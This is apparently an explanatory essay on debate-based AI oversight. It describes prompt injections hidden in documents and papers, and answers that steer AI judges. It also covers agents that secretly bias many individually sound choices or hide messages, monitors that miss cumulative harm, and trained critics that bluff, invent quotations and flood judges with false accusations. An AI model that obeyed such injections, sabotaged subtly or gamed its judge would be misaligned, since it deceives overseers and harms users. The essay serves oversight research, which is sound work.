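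Removal works less well as a way to search. When Jia and colleagues removed passages one at a time and measured the effect, the passages they picked out matched the true injection with scores of only 0.25 to 0.76. Choosing a cutoff was hard, and the scores were less informative when the model didn't carry out the injected task. If the supplier's report has 3,000 paragraphs, searching it this way also takes at least 3,000 runs, while testing one accusation takes a few dozen.

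### Why the judge can trust the comparison

For the supplier's report, a technician could set up an isolated computer with dummy files and an email system that delivers nothing. The technician asks the AI model for a summary 20 times with each version of the report, because a model may respond differently each time. The results might look like this:

| Report given to the model | Runs in which it tried to send files |
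|---|---|
| As received | 14 of 20 |
| Without the accused sentence | 0 of 20 |
| Without a different sentence from the appendix | 13 of 20 |

If the accused sentence made no difference, the chance of all 14 attempts in the first two rows falling in the first row would be about one in 600,000. The third row shows that deleting an arbitrary sentence doesn't stop the behaviour.

Like the login tests on the file server, this comparison provides evidence that anyone can reproduce, and the judge doesn't have to read the other 299 pages or understand how the model works. The judge does have to look at what changed, because deleting a legitimate sentence about prices would also change the summary. Sending files to a stranger, however, was never part of the task.

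As with the file server, a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence. The model may not have followed an instruction that another model would, or the instruction may apply only under certain conditions. Kim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could spread an instruction over several passages, so that removing any one has little effect.

The same test works when the AI wrote the instruction. The technician gives a separate scoring model the output with and without the flagged passage. If a refusal scores well only when invented rules follow it, the judge can see that the rules were there to raise the score.

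### When the excerpt instructs the judge

When a critic quotes a hidden instruction as its best evidence against a report, the quotation might persuade an AI judge to approve the report instead. Verifying the quotation doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms that the instruction was copied exactly.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found this kind of weakness in WebArena, a test for AI agents that use websites. WebArena's software inserted the agent's final answer into the AI judge's instructions with nothing to separate the two. An answer written as guidance for the judge could therefore change the verdict. Keeping the judge's identity secret may not help much. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack developed on a small public model that also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4, both now outdated.

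The problem could also undermine the critic's training. If the critic often loses because the judge obeys the instructions it quotes, the critic might learn not to point out hidden instructions.

The simplest defence is to mark the excerpt as data, for instance by putting it between special symbols and telling the judge not to obey it. This helped little in the first table, where the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 96% on full papers and from 92% to 91% on abstracts. Showing the judge a short excerpt therefore doesn't make marking reliable.

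Training a model to ignore instructions in data worked much better on short texts. The trained model in the table never obeyed the instruction when it saw only the abstract, which is an advantage for a judge who sees only excerpts. But such training isn't always enough. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind, but the model failed to detect the invented-policy trick even after Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote its judging instructions to target it.

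A paraphrase keeps the exact wording from the judge, which may matter when an attacker has tuned each word to a model. For example, the judge could read only that the passage contains an instruction for an AI to send files to an outside address. The judge has to trust whoever wrote the paraphrase, so the defender should be able to challenge it. It is safer to label the sentence "passage 1" and give the judge only the results of the removal test.

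A company can also give the excerpt to a separate judge whose only task is to decide whether it contains an injection. The model that applies AgentWatcher's rules does this, and its results suggest that a model can examine an instruction without obeying it. This judge should have no access to files or email, so that an injection could at worst cause a wrong verdict. When a wrong verdict would do too much harm, a person should check the passage. Reading one sentence takes seconds, although people can misjudge where it came from.

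### Hidden instructions in research papers

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some of them ask an AI model to write the review. In 2025, researchers discovered instructions to these models that authors had hidden in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts these instructions by type. Most were to write a favourable review, some were to recommend acceptance, and a few listed strengths to praise. Murray puts the number of papers at 18, all posted online before formal publication.

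In 2026, ICML used the same technique to catch reviewers who broke its rules on LLM use (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told any AI model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

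The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They identified 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, and a person checked every case. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer responsible for the submission had broken the rule. The method mostly catches careless reviewers, since anyone who knows about the hidden instruction can remove it. Models also don't always follow the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline.

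The removal test doesn't distinguish these two uses, because deleting the hidden sentence changes the review an AI model writes in both cases. The judge also has to consider who authorised the instruction and whether readers were meant to see it.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer for another conference, NeurIPS, found a hidden instruction when he converted a paper to a Word document. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He withdrew the rejection after finding instructions in a second paper and learning from an online discussion that other reviewers had seen them too. The conference organisers had added the instructions, and they told reviewers who noticed them not to penalise the papers.

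The text of an instruction doesn't reliably show who authorised it. In *LongPIBench*, fake messages from conference organisers were more effective than the older attacks because they appeared to carry the organisers' authority. To check who authorised an instruction, the judge should ask the supposed author through a separate channel or compare versions of the file. Sara Atito, another NeurIPS reviewer, found the instruction in the organisers' copy of her paper. Her original would show that she hadn't put it there.

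Secrecy is a reason to object to an instruction, but not a conclusive one. The authors hid their instructions from the people whose decision they wanted to influence. ICML also hid its instruction from reviewers, but the reviewers had agreed to the rule it enforced, and the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period. Some researchers still object. Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on, while Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

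In the debate over the supplier's report, the defender could win by producing a record that the company approved the instruction. A supplier might reasonably ask AI models to copy its part numbers exactly, preferably in a sentence that people can see. But it has no authority over the company's other documents, so unless the company agreed, the judge should rule against the instruction to send them, even if the supplier printed it in bold.

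## Harm that no single excerpt shows

The instruction in the supplier's report is harmful by itself, so a critic can show the judge all the evidence by quoting it. Other harms come from a combination of passages that would each be acceptable alone. Step 137 of the adhesive plan, for example, is dangerous only in combination with two earlier steps, so quoting only that step was not enough.

For example, a hospital's care plan might list nitroglycerin for chest pain on page 12 and sildenafil for another condition on page 47. Doctors routinely prescribe each drug, but taking them together can make a patient's blood pressure fall dangerously. A reviewer who checked one page at a time would approve both prescriptions.

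Software can fail in the same way. Suppose one section of a file server's code records each file's owner as an account number. Another section, thousands of lines away, gives each new employee the lowest number not in use. Each choice is reasonable on its own. But when an employee leaves and a new one gets their number, the new employee can open all of the former employee's files.

### Showing the judge a combination

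The critic's witness now consists of at least two excerpts and a claim about how they combine:

1. This line records ownership by account number.
2. This line reuses the numbers of people who have left.
3. Therefore a newcomer can open a former employee's files.

As with a single location, the critic has to commit to all three locations at the start. The defender can answer by revealing something the critic left out, such as a section that reassigns a person's files before their number becomes free.

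A technician can then create an account, save a file, delete the account, create another and try to open the file. Repeating this on two altered copies of the program shows whether both lines matter:

| Version of the program | Can the newcomer open the old file? |
|---|---|
| As delivered | Yes |
| Ownership recorded by a permanent ID | No |
| Account numbers never reused | No |

The company can fix the fault by changing either line, so it makes little sense to ask which is the harmful section. For a combination of k pieces, the technician needs k + 1 runs to show that every piece is necessary.

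### Finding a combination and checking it

An output with n sections contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger combinations grows much faster. The table shows how long a critic would need to try every combination of 1,000 sections if it checked one per second.

| Pieces in the combination | Combinations | Time to try them all | Excerpts the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 |
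| 2 | 499,500 | 5.8 days | 2 |
| 3 | about 166 million | 5.3 years | 3 |
| 4 | about 41 billion | 1,300 years | 4 |

Once the critic has named a pair of excerpts, the judge has to read only those two, however many pairs the critic had to consider. If the critic can find the pair, debate could save the judge even more work than it does when a single section is harmful.

Considering pairs of sections also produces more false suspicions. In an output with 1,000 sections, a critic that wrongly suspects 1% of harmless pairs has about 5,000 false suspects, compared with ten if it considers sections individually at the same error rate.

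To avoid trying every pair, a sensible critic would list what each section reads or changes and compare only sections that affect the same thing, such as account numbers. If each section shares something with ten others, only 5,000 pairs remain. This works less well when the output doesn't show the connection. In the care plan, for example, nothing on the two pages links the medicines, so the critic has to know how they act on the body.

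People find combinations hard to spot even in a small space, as the nurses in Lee and colleagues' mock hospital room did.

### When checking becomes hard too

Checking is easy only when there are few excerpts. If harm depends on 20 sections, the judge has 20 excerpts to read and 190 pairs of excerpts that might interact. A judge with an independent 95% chance of understanding each excerpt correctly would understand all 20 only 36% of the time.

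The harm can also be a small bias across hundreds of choices. Imagine an AI agent that makes 400 purchases a year from two suppliers with equal prices and quality. An agent with no preference would choose each supplier about 200 times. One that secretly favours supplier A might choose it 240 times, and no single purchase would look wrong. A judge who saw only ten of the purchases would have little evidence of the bias, because an impartial agent would choose A at least six times in 38% of such samples.

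An impartial agent would reach 240 over the full year less than once in 20,000 times. The best evidence is therefore a count, which software can make from the complete record. The judge still has to decide whether the suppliers were equally good, since faster delivery could explain the difference. The critic should also specify the pattern before anyone counts it in a new set of purchases. A critic that searched 1,000 unrelated patterns would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that looked like a one-in-1,000 coincidence.

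A low average error rate gives little reassurance about an AI that can choose when to make errors. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, the AI controls where they occur.

### Combining many pieces of evidence

A case about combined harm may rest on many lines of argument, but a debate follows only one. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. The debaters then narrow their disagreement to a single consideration.

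This works perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition. If 30 steps in the adhesive plan each expose the technician to 5% of the daily limit for a solvent, the total is 150%. A defender that reports 90% must have at least one subtotal wrong, and the critic can find it by bisection. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether the method gives the right answer in general. The method would fail for two solvents that are more toxic together than their separate doses suggest, because every subtotal could be correct while the sum understates the harm.

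Disputing even an average this way takes several rounds, because the debaters have to keep dividing the data into smaller groups. They also have to describe each group in a way the judge understands.

Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater can win by refuting a single point causes another difficulty. Suppose the critic has 20 independent signs that a program is harmful, each of which raises the odds of harm by a factor of 1.3. Together they raise the odds by a factor of about 190. If the defender shows that one sign is worthless, the other 19 still raise the odds by a factor of about 146, so the critic shouldn't lose. Having debaters state their confidence in each point is meant to prevent this, but the researchers wanted experiments before relying on such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

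The calculation also changes if the signs aren't independent. If all 20 come from one unreliable test, they may provide little more evidence than one sign. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, their combined support is far weaker than it looks, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

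Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem, because a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, there are three facts: the result of each coin and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing debate protocols don't have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

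A newer protocol at least lets independent evidence count together. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover, here the defender, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, here the critic, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks a probability it disputes and says whether it is too high or too low.
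4. They debate that claim in the same way, until a person can judge what remains.

If neither debater can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins. For example, when a programmer submits a complex change to a program, the reviewer may doubt that any one test proves the change correct, but many tests together can make it likely that the change is correct.

The protocol accepts an argument only if small changes in the probabilities can't overturn its conclusion. A claim that 1,000 sections are all safe can easily fail this condition because one harmful section would make it false, just as one bad clause can ruin a contract. The defender of a safe program would need a more robust argument, perhaps based on many overlapping tests.

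Such an argument still requires the judge to know which tests are independent. How to determine this in practice is one of the research problems listed in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

### A simulation with no wrong step

When a plan depends on chance, a defender may support it with a simulation. For example, a drainage plan might be for a region where each day has an independent 30% chance of rain. The defender presents a simulation in which 60 days in a row stay dry, so the drains never overflow. The chance of this is about one in two billion, but the critic can't win by pointing to one day, because each day had a 70% chance of being dry.

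In this case the critic can point to the total rainfall. Irving and colleagues call this kind of evidence an implausibility witness, meaning a measurement that shows the random variations failing to cancel out as they should. They doubt that every misleading simulation has one. The critic could instead show a second plausible simulation in which the drains overflow. This would be good evidence that one simulation can't settle the question, but a dishonest critic could use the same reply against a fair simulation.

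Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later doubly-efficient debate protocol stops either debater from choosing the outcomes. For each step, the defender states the probability of rain. Each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, and it rains if the result is below the stated probability. If the stated probability is 0.30 and the numbers are 0.85 and 0.40, the result is 0.25, so it rains. The result is random as long as at least one debater picks its number at random. The critic can still challenge the stated probability, which people then check.

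The stated probabilities can also contain a bias that is too small to notice at any one step. In a simulation with T steps, changes of around 1/T in each probability can add up to a large change in the result. With 10,000 steps, each change is about 0.01 percentage points, and detecting it could take about 100 million repetitions of a single yes-or-no judgement. The protocol also has to produce the random outcomes itself, so it can't remove a bias from choices that an AI made before the debate began.

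### Choices that look equally good

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) addresses an AI that misuses choices its judge has no reason to question. For example, an AI might advise researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice could be sound, while the AI systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. More generally, the AI earns almost the highest possible visible reward, R, and uses its remaining freedom to increase a secret reward, S. It could also use that freedom to leave hidden messages.

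Random choices would prevent this, but rewarding randomness isn't enough, because a model could vary the names in a program and keep the same weakness every time. Another idea is to accept only solutions whose hash starts with k zeros. Finding one takes about 2ᵏ attempts, and k might have to be in the thousands. The model could also keep rewording a harmful solution until it passed.

Pfau and Irving propose a game between Alice, who writes the output, and Bob:

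1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice writes an output.
3. If Bob's test doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can write an output that scores about as well and that his test accepts.

"Evil" is only a label here, and Bob doesn't have to know what Alice wants. Suppose ten code libraries suit a program equally well, and Alice always uses the one with a weakness she can exploit. Bob can label that library evil, write an equally good program with another, and win every time. Alice does best by choosing at random, which limits Bob to one win in ten. Over 100 programs, she would then use the weak library about ten times instead of 100.

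With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium has Alice choosing uniformly among all the highest-scoring outputs. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. This would be true if each bad output were a good one with a subtle flaw that somebody could remove without lowering its score much. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs would be good.

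Real models don't have unlimited computing power, so Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to tests that he can describe in a short prompt. Bob could then ignore differences that don't matter, such as arbitrary variable names. But the game would protect only against harms that Bob can distinguish using a short prompt. Bob might also collude with Alice if they have the same goals.

A guarantee of only half is poor for the file server, where one backdoor is enough to compromise it. A commenter on the proposal raised the more basic objection that if Bob can choose a test that detects harm, he can also reverse it to label harmless outputs evil. An Alice who always wrote harmless programs would then lose, and the game would reward her for being harmful about half the time.

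The reply was that most of Bob's possible tests have nothing to do with safety, and that outputs serving a harmful aim are hard to write without lowering the visible score, so Bob would have little reason to choose the reversed test. One concession in the reply was that the game probably can't prevent all harm from backdoors in code. Preventing Alice's choices from repeatedly serving the same hidden aim is a more realistic goal, and it would help against the purchasing agent that favours one supplier.

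The same commenter preferred to keep the AI close to what a person would do. A person would continue some of the AI's unfinished work, a second model would learn to imitate those continuations, and training would penalise the AI for departing from them. This directly discourages strange choices. The reply was that this method could limit the AI to human ability and would require a steady supply of human work.

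The commenter also argued that the research example doesn't need a new game. An ordinary critic could win by pointing out the missing advice, if people would then recognise it. The game is most useful when nobody can explain the harm, or when the judge can't look at enough separate choices together.

Pfau and Irving have suggested training a model to write vulnerable code, then checking whether the game brings its rate of vulnerabilities back to normal. According to UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, methods for this problem still need to be tested, and a simple benchmark for it still needs to be built. There is also little evidence yet of models misusing their choices in this way. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety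 research. But a slight bias across many individually sound choices would be among the hardest kinds of sabotage to confirm.

### Testing the whole output

The company can often avoid searching for harmful combinations of sections by testing what the finished output does. For the file server, it could set a rule that no new account may open an earlier user's private files. Software can then try short sequences of ordinary actions and report any that break this rule. If the server has ten basic actions, there are only 100,000 sequences of five, whether the program has 1,000 sections or a million. A failed test also gives a starting point to the critic, who can trace which sections ran.

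Testing the output is the best response when a safe test exists and somebody can state what must not happen. A test of five actions would miss a fault that takes six to trigger, and testers can't give a patient two medicines just to see whether they interact. For the care plan, software can instead compare the complete list of medicines with a database of known interactions, which requires no search through the pages.

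### Keeping track of cumulative effects

For plans and AI agents, a critic can keep a running record instead of making many comparisons. The adhesive plan has 19,900 pairs of steps, but a critic that lists what each container holds needs to update the list only 200 times. At step 137, the list shows bleach going into an acid. A running total of solvent exposure would also catch the 30 small doses. A record helps only with what somebody decided to track.

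Many safety monitors for AI agents keep no such record. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that they typically process each decision independently, which makes it hard to detect a risk that builds up through individually harmless actions. It proposes a monitor that keeps track of earlier steps so that it can intervene before the damage is irreversible. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists several monitors that read an agent's sequence of actions, including one whose test measures how early a monitor detects harm.

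The same action can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying an image, which is normal during a backup but harmful when an agent does it to steal data. All four monitors in the study detected harmful computer tasks less often than plainly malicious requests. Their detection rates usually fell moderately further when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning. A monitor that depends on this reasoning could miss harm if the agent left out its real purpose.

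A record of one task may also be too short to show the harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) discusses harm that builds up across many conversations, such as an AI influencing a user's beliefs and choices. Auditing each conversation separately can't measure this harm, because measuring it requires comparing how people think and act with how they would have without the system's influence.

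### Explaining choices or leaving them to chance

The company could require the defender to justify choices that seem arbitrary, as it would for a constant in encryption software. This works when there is a good reason to favour one option, but when the options are equally good, an AI can invent a plausible reason for whichever it prefers.

It would be safer to have the defender list the options it considers equally good and let software choose among them at random. The purchasing agent could not favour supplier A once both suppliers were on the list. The defender could still leave good options off, but the critic can point to a missing supplier, which is much easier to judge than a slight preference across 400 purchases. Random choice is a bad idea when the options only look equal to the judge, because it could throw away the defender's better knowledge.

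### Asking for simpler outputs

A shorter output leaves fewer combinations of sections to examine. Cutting a program from 1,000 sections to 100 reduces the number of pairs about a hundredfold and the number of triples about a thousandfold. If the program has to stay long, dividing it into ten equal parts that can't affect each other cuts the number of pairs to examine by 90%.

For large collections of research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest what they call compactification, in which an AI agent writes a small number of new papers that capture what the whole collection established. A separate agent reads only these papers and tries to predict the original conclusions, and the first agent earns a higher score when the predictions are accurate. People then have less to read and fewer correlations to untangle. If the first agent instead selected the most important existing papers, people would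 also have less to read, but they would have to trust its selection.

Compactification is still a proposal. Its score measures whether the new papers reproduce the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If the collection rests on a mistaken theory, an accurate short version will repeat the mistake, though it may make the theory easier for a critic to find and quote.

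## False accusations and flooding of the judge's attention

A critic that can explain how harmless-looking pieces add up to a danger can also make harmless pieces look dangerous. It has an incentive to do this because it gains whenever the judge believes an accusation, true or false, and loses nothing if the accusation fails.

### Why most condemnations can be wrong

Suppose a company checks 1,000 programs, ten of which contain sabotage, and the critic accuses a section of every one. The judge condemns 80% of the sabotaged programs and 5% of the clean ones:

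| | Programs | Condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 10 | 8 |
| Clean | 990 | about 50 |

Only 8 of the roughly 58 condemnations (14%) are right, because the judge wrongly condemns one clean program in 20 and there are 99 clean programs for every sabotaged one. For half of the condemnations to be right, the judge could condemn no more than about 0.8% of the clean programs.

A more restrained critic would help as much as a better judge. If the critic accused all ten sabotaged programs but only 99 of the clean ones, the same judge would condemn about five clean programs, and 62% of its condemnations would be right. If the critic could instead make ten accusations against each program, and each false accusation had an independent 5% chance of convincing the judge, the judge would condemn 40% of the clean programs, or almost 400 of them.

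Wrongly condemning programs wastes work and weakens the company's defences. Engineers who have investigated 50 false alarms are likely to take less care over the next alarm, which may be real.

### Google DeepMind's word limits

A debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows what critics learn from this reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both defender and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debaters' model initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

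The debaters split the judge's votes between them, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. Debate's peak accuracy of 74.7% closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic (72.6%) and training on the true answers (77.3%). These figures come from only four training runs with debate, three without a critic and one on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

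These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic began writing much longer messages and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' post about the study. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy peaked at a similar level under all three limits.

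The limits prevented the collapse but didn't make the critic honest. It learned to point out steps that the defender really had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. Software that checks quotations against the solution would catch the invented ones, but not a false claim about what a real line means.

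A judge can resist this kind of bluff by checking the accusation. In one debate, the defender had correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the case, found no contradiction and sided with the defender. It could do this because it had the whole solution and could follow the mathematics. A judge that treats the critique as evidence in itself, as one of Elasky and colleagues' judges tended to, would have been easier to fool.

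Kenton and colleagues now expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also worry that rules that require brevity could leave a critic unable to explain a subtle error.

### When a lying critic still helps

In Google DeepMind's plan, the critic doesn't have to be truthful. After training, developers keep only the defender's first answer, so the critic has done its job if the defender learns to write better solutions. The researchers compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for one side, whether or not that side is right.

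In experiments posted earlier in 2026, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it often agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the defender could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions themselves kept improving.

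Kenton and colleagues saw much less exploitation of the judge than Wells and colleagues did, and suggest that the set-up explains the difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its easier problems, which is probably why they restricted its reasoning. They blame the rules of their debate, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the defender can show to be spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously.

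A company that holds a debate about a finished program needs the verdict to be right. A judge that rejects nearly everything may still be good enough for training, but its verdicts don't show the company which programs to repair. A critic's success in training is therefore weak evidence that it would make a good auditor.

Developers could avoid the problem by using a critic that nobody has trained to beat the judge, but the evidence that such a critic helps is mixed. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. But they also cite experiments by Gould and colleagues, who picked the best of several attempts instead of training a model. In those experiments, adding a critic made the solutions more accurate, and optimising the critic added little further improvement.

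### Reviewers that reject correct code

AI models also make false accusations even when they aren't rewarded for winning. McAleese and colleagues found this in 2024 with CriticGPT, OpenAI's code reviewer. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones, so the researchers had to balance the two. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

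In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured false alarms directly. They took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models whether each program met its description. The models couldn't run the code. In one version of the test, the models gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain and repair any program they rejected. The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

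| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only → with explanation and repair | Buggy programs accepted, verdict only → with explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 73% | 2% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 36% | 2% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 34% | 9% → 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% → 49% | 7% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 84% | 17% → 6% |

GPT-4o caught every buggy program when it had to explain and repair its rejections, but its rejections became much weaker evidence of a bug. A rejection multiplied the odds that a program was buggy by about 3.7 when GPT-4o gave only a verdict, but by only about 1.4 when it also had to explain and repair.

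The models gave reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of these, they claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, they rejected the program for breaking a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so a rule against nitpicking would prevent few false rejections.

These models are outdated, and stronger ones may do better. The result is still a warning for debate, because a critic also has to name a fault and explain it. Asking for an explanation could push even an honest critic to claim a fault that isn't there.

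### A flaw that more than 80 agents accepted

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily remove false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in widely used software, in which some AI agents argued that a suspected flaw was real and others tried to disprove it. Some of the sceptical agents saw the claim without the reasoning behind it, so that the argument for the flaw couldn't sway them. The process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws.

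Early in the project, the agents reported a padding oracle in OpenSSL, an encryption library. This kind of flaw lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending many altered copies and watching how the program responds to each. Ten agents assigned to review the claim all confirmed it, and Agarwal says more than 80 agents endorsed it in total. Another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three tests. The program gave identical responses in two cases where the attack needed them to differ, so the flaw did not exist.

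All of the agents had wrongly assumed that OpenSSL recovers the real key whenever a message appears to be correctly formatted. OpenSSL recovers a wrong key from an attacker's altered copies, and that key then fails the next check in the same way as a badly formatted message.

If ten reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of accepting a false claim, all ten would accept it about once in ten million times. But agents trained on similar data aren't independent, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers.

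Agents can also miss real harm even when they all agree. The agents all rejected a suspected flaw in lcms2, a library for managing colours in images, because an attacker seemed to need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered the flaw, which later received an official vulnerability number.

A critic can also exaggerate a real flaw. Agarwal's sceptical agents reviewed nine severity ratings and lowered eight. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way, and did not measure how many real flaws it missed.

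### The end of curl's bug bounty

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have dealt with a flood of accusations. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security vulnerabilities. Like a critic in debate, the reporter gained if the claim succeeded and lost nothing if it failed. AI models then made plausible reports almost effortless to write. Agarwal writes that the share of reports the project could confirm fell below 5%.

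Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, describes seven reports that the curl project received within 16 hours. Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes that some described real bugs and that dealing with them took a good while, but none turned out to be a vulnerability. Curl's bug bounty officially ended on 31 January, as he had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

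Invented reports then largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that they are no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports now describe real vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI. Removing the payment may have helped, but AI models also improved during this time, and the project changed how it received reports.

The flood continued, with reports arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Suppose the project used to receive 100 reports in a given period, of which at most five were real. It would now receive 200, of which about 31 would be real. It would learn of at least six times as many vulnerabilities, but it would also have to examine and reject about 169 reports, compared with at least 95 before.

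Many of these reports are honest. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, writes that one of that week's seven reports was accurate, and that reports often describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying that his wife had, for the first time in his life, voiced concerns about his working hours.

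A rule against lying would do little for a judge flooded with claims. The judge would also need critics to combine duplicate claims and put those about the most dangerous problems first.

### Charging for failed accusations

The most direct deterrent is a penalty. Suppose the critic gains 1 if the judge condemns the accused section, loses L if the judge clears it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the judge condemns with probability p, an accusation earns the critic on average

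p − (1 − p)L.

The table shows this average for harmless code and for three kinds of backdoor.

| Accused section | Chance of condemnation | No penalty | L = 0.25 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code | 5% | +0.05 | −0.19 | −0.90 |
| Backdoor the judge usually recognises | 80% | +0.80 | +0.75 | +0.60 |
| Backdoor the judge sometimes recognises | 30% | +0.30 | +0.13 | −0.40 |
| Backdoor that looks harmless to the judge | 5% | +0.05 | −0.19 | −0.90 |

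A small penalty works well here. With L at 0.25, a dishonest critic loses by flagging harmless code, while an honest one still gains by reporting a backdoor that the judge recognises only 30% of the time. With L at 1, the honest critic does better by not reporting that backdoor. No penalty can separate the first row from the last, because the judge treats the two sections alike.

A large penalty would also silence a critic that has good reason for suspicion but isn't sure. If the critic estimates a 40% chance that a section contains a backdoor of the kind the judge usually recognises, the judge will condemn the section with probability 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5%, or 35%. With L at 1, the critic would lose 0.30 on average by flagging the section, even though few companies would want to install a program with a 40% chance of containing a backdoor.

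One solution is to let the critic state how confident it is and penalize it less for a false accusation if it said it was unsure. The penalty could also depend on what went wrong. An honest critic never needs to invent a quotation, so the company can punish that severely without discouraging honest reports. It should be more lenient when the judge wasn't convinced, because the judge may have misunderstood an honest critic's accusation. Forfeited deposits work in blockchain disputes because the referee can establish exactly who was wrong, which a judge of AI debaters can't always do.

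### Credit for finding no flaw

The company could instead give the critic a small reward for saying "no flaw found". If that reward were 0.2, the critic would do better to clear a harmless program than to accuse it, which earns 0.05 on average. The critic would still report a backdoor that the judge recognises 80% of the time, but not one that the judge recognises only 15% of the time.

A critic could collect the credit for reporting no flaw without reading anything. If one program in 100 contains a backdoor that the judge usually recognises, a critic that found every backdoor would earn only 0.006 more per program than one that always reported no flaw. A critic trying to let a backdoor through would also receive credit for not reporting it.

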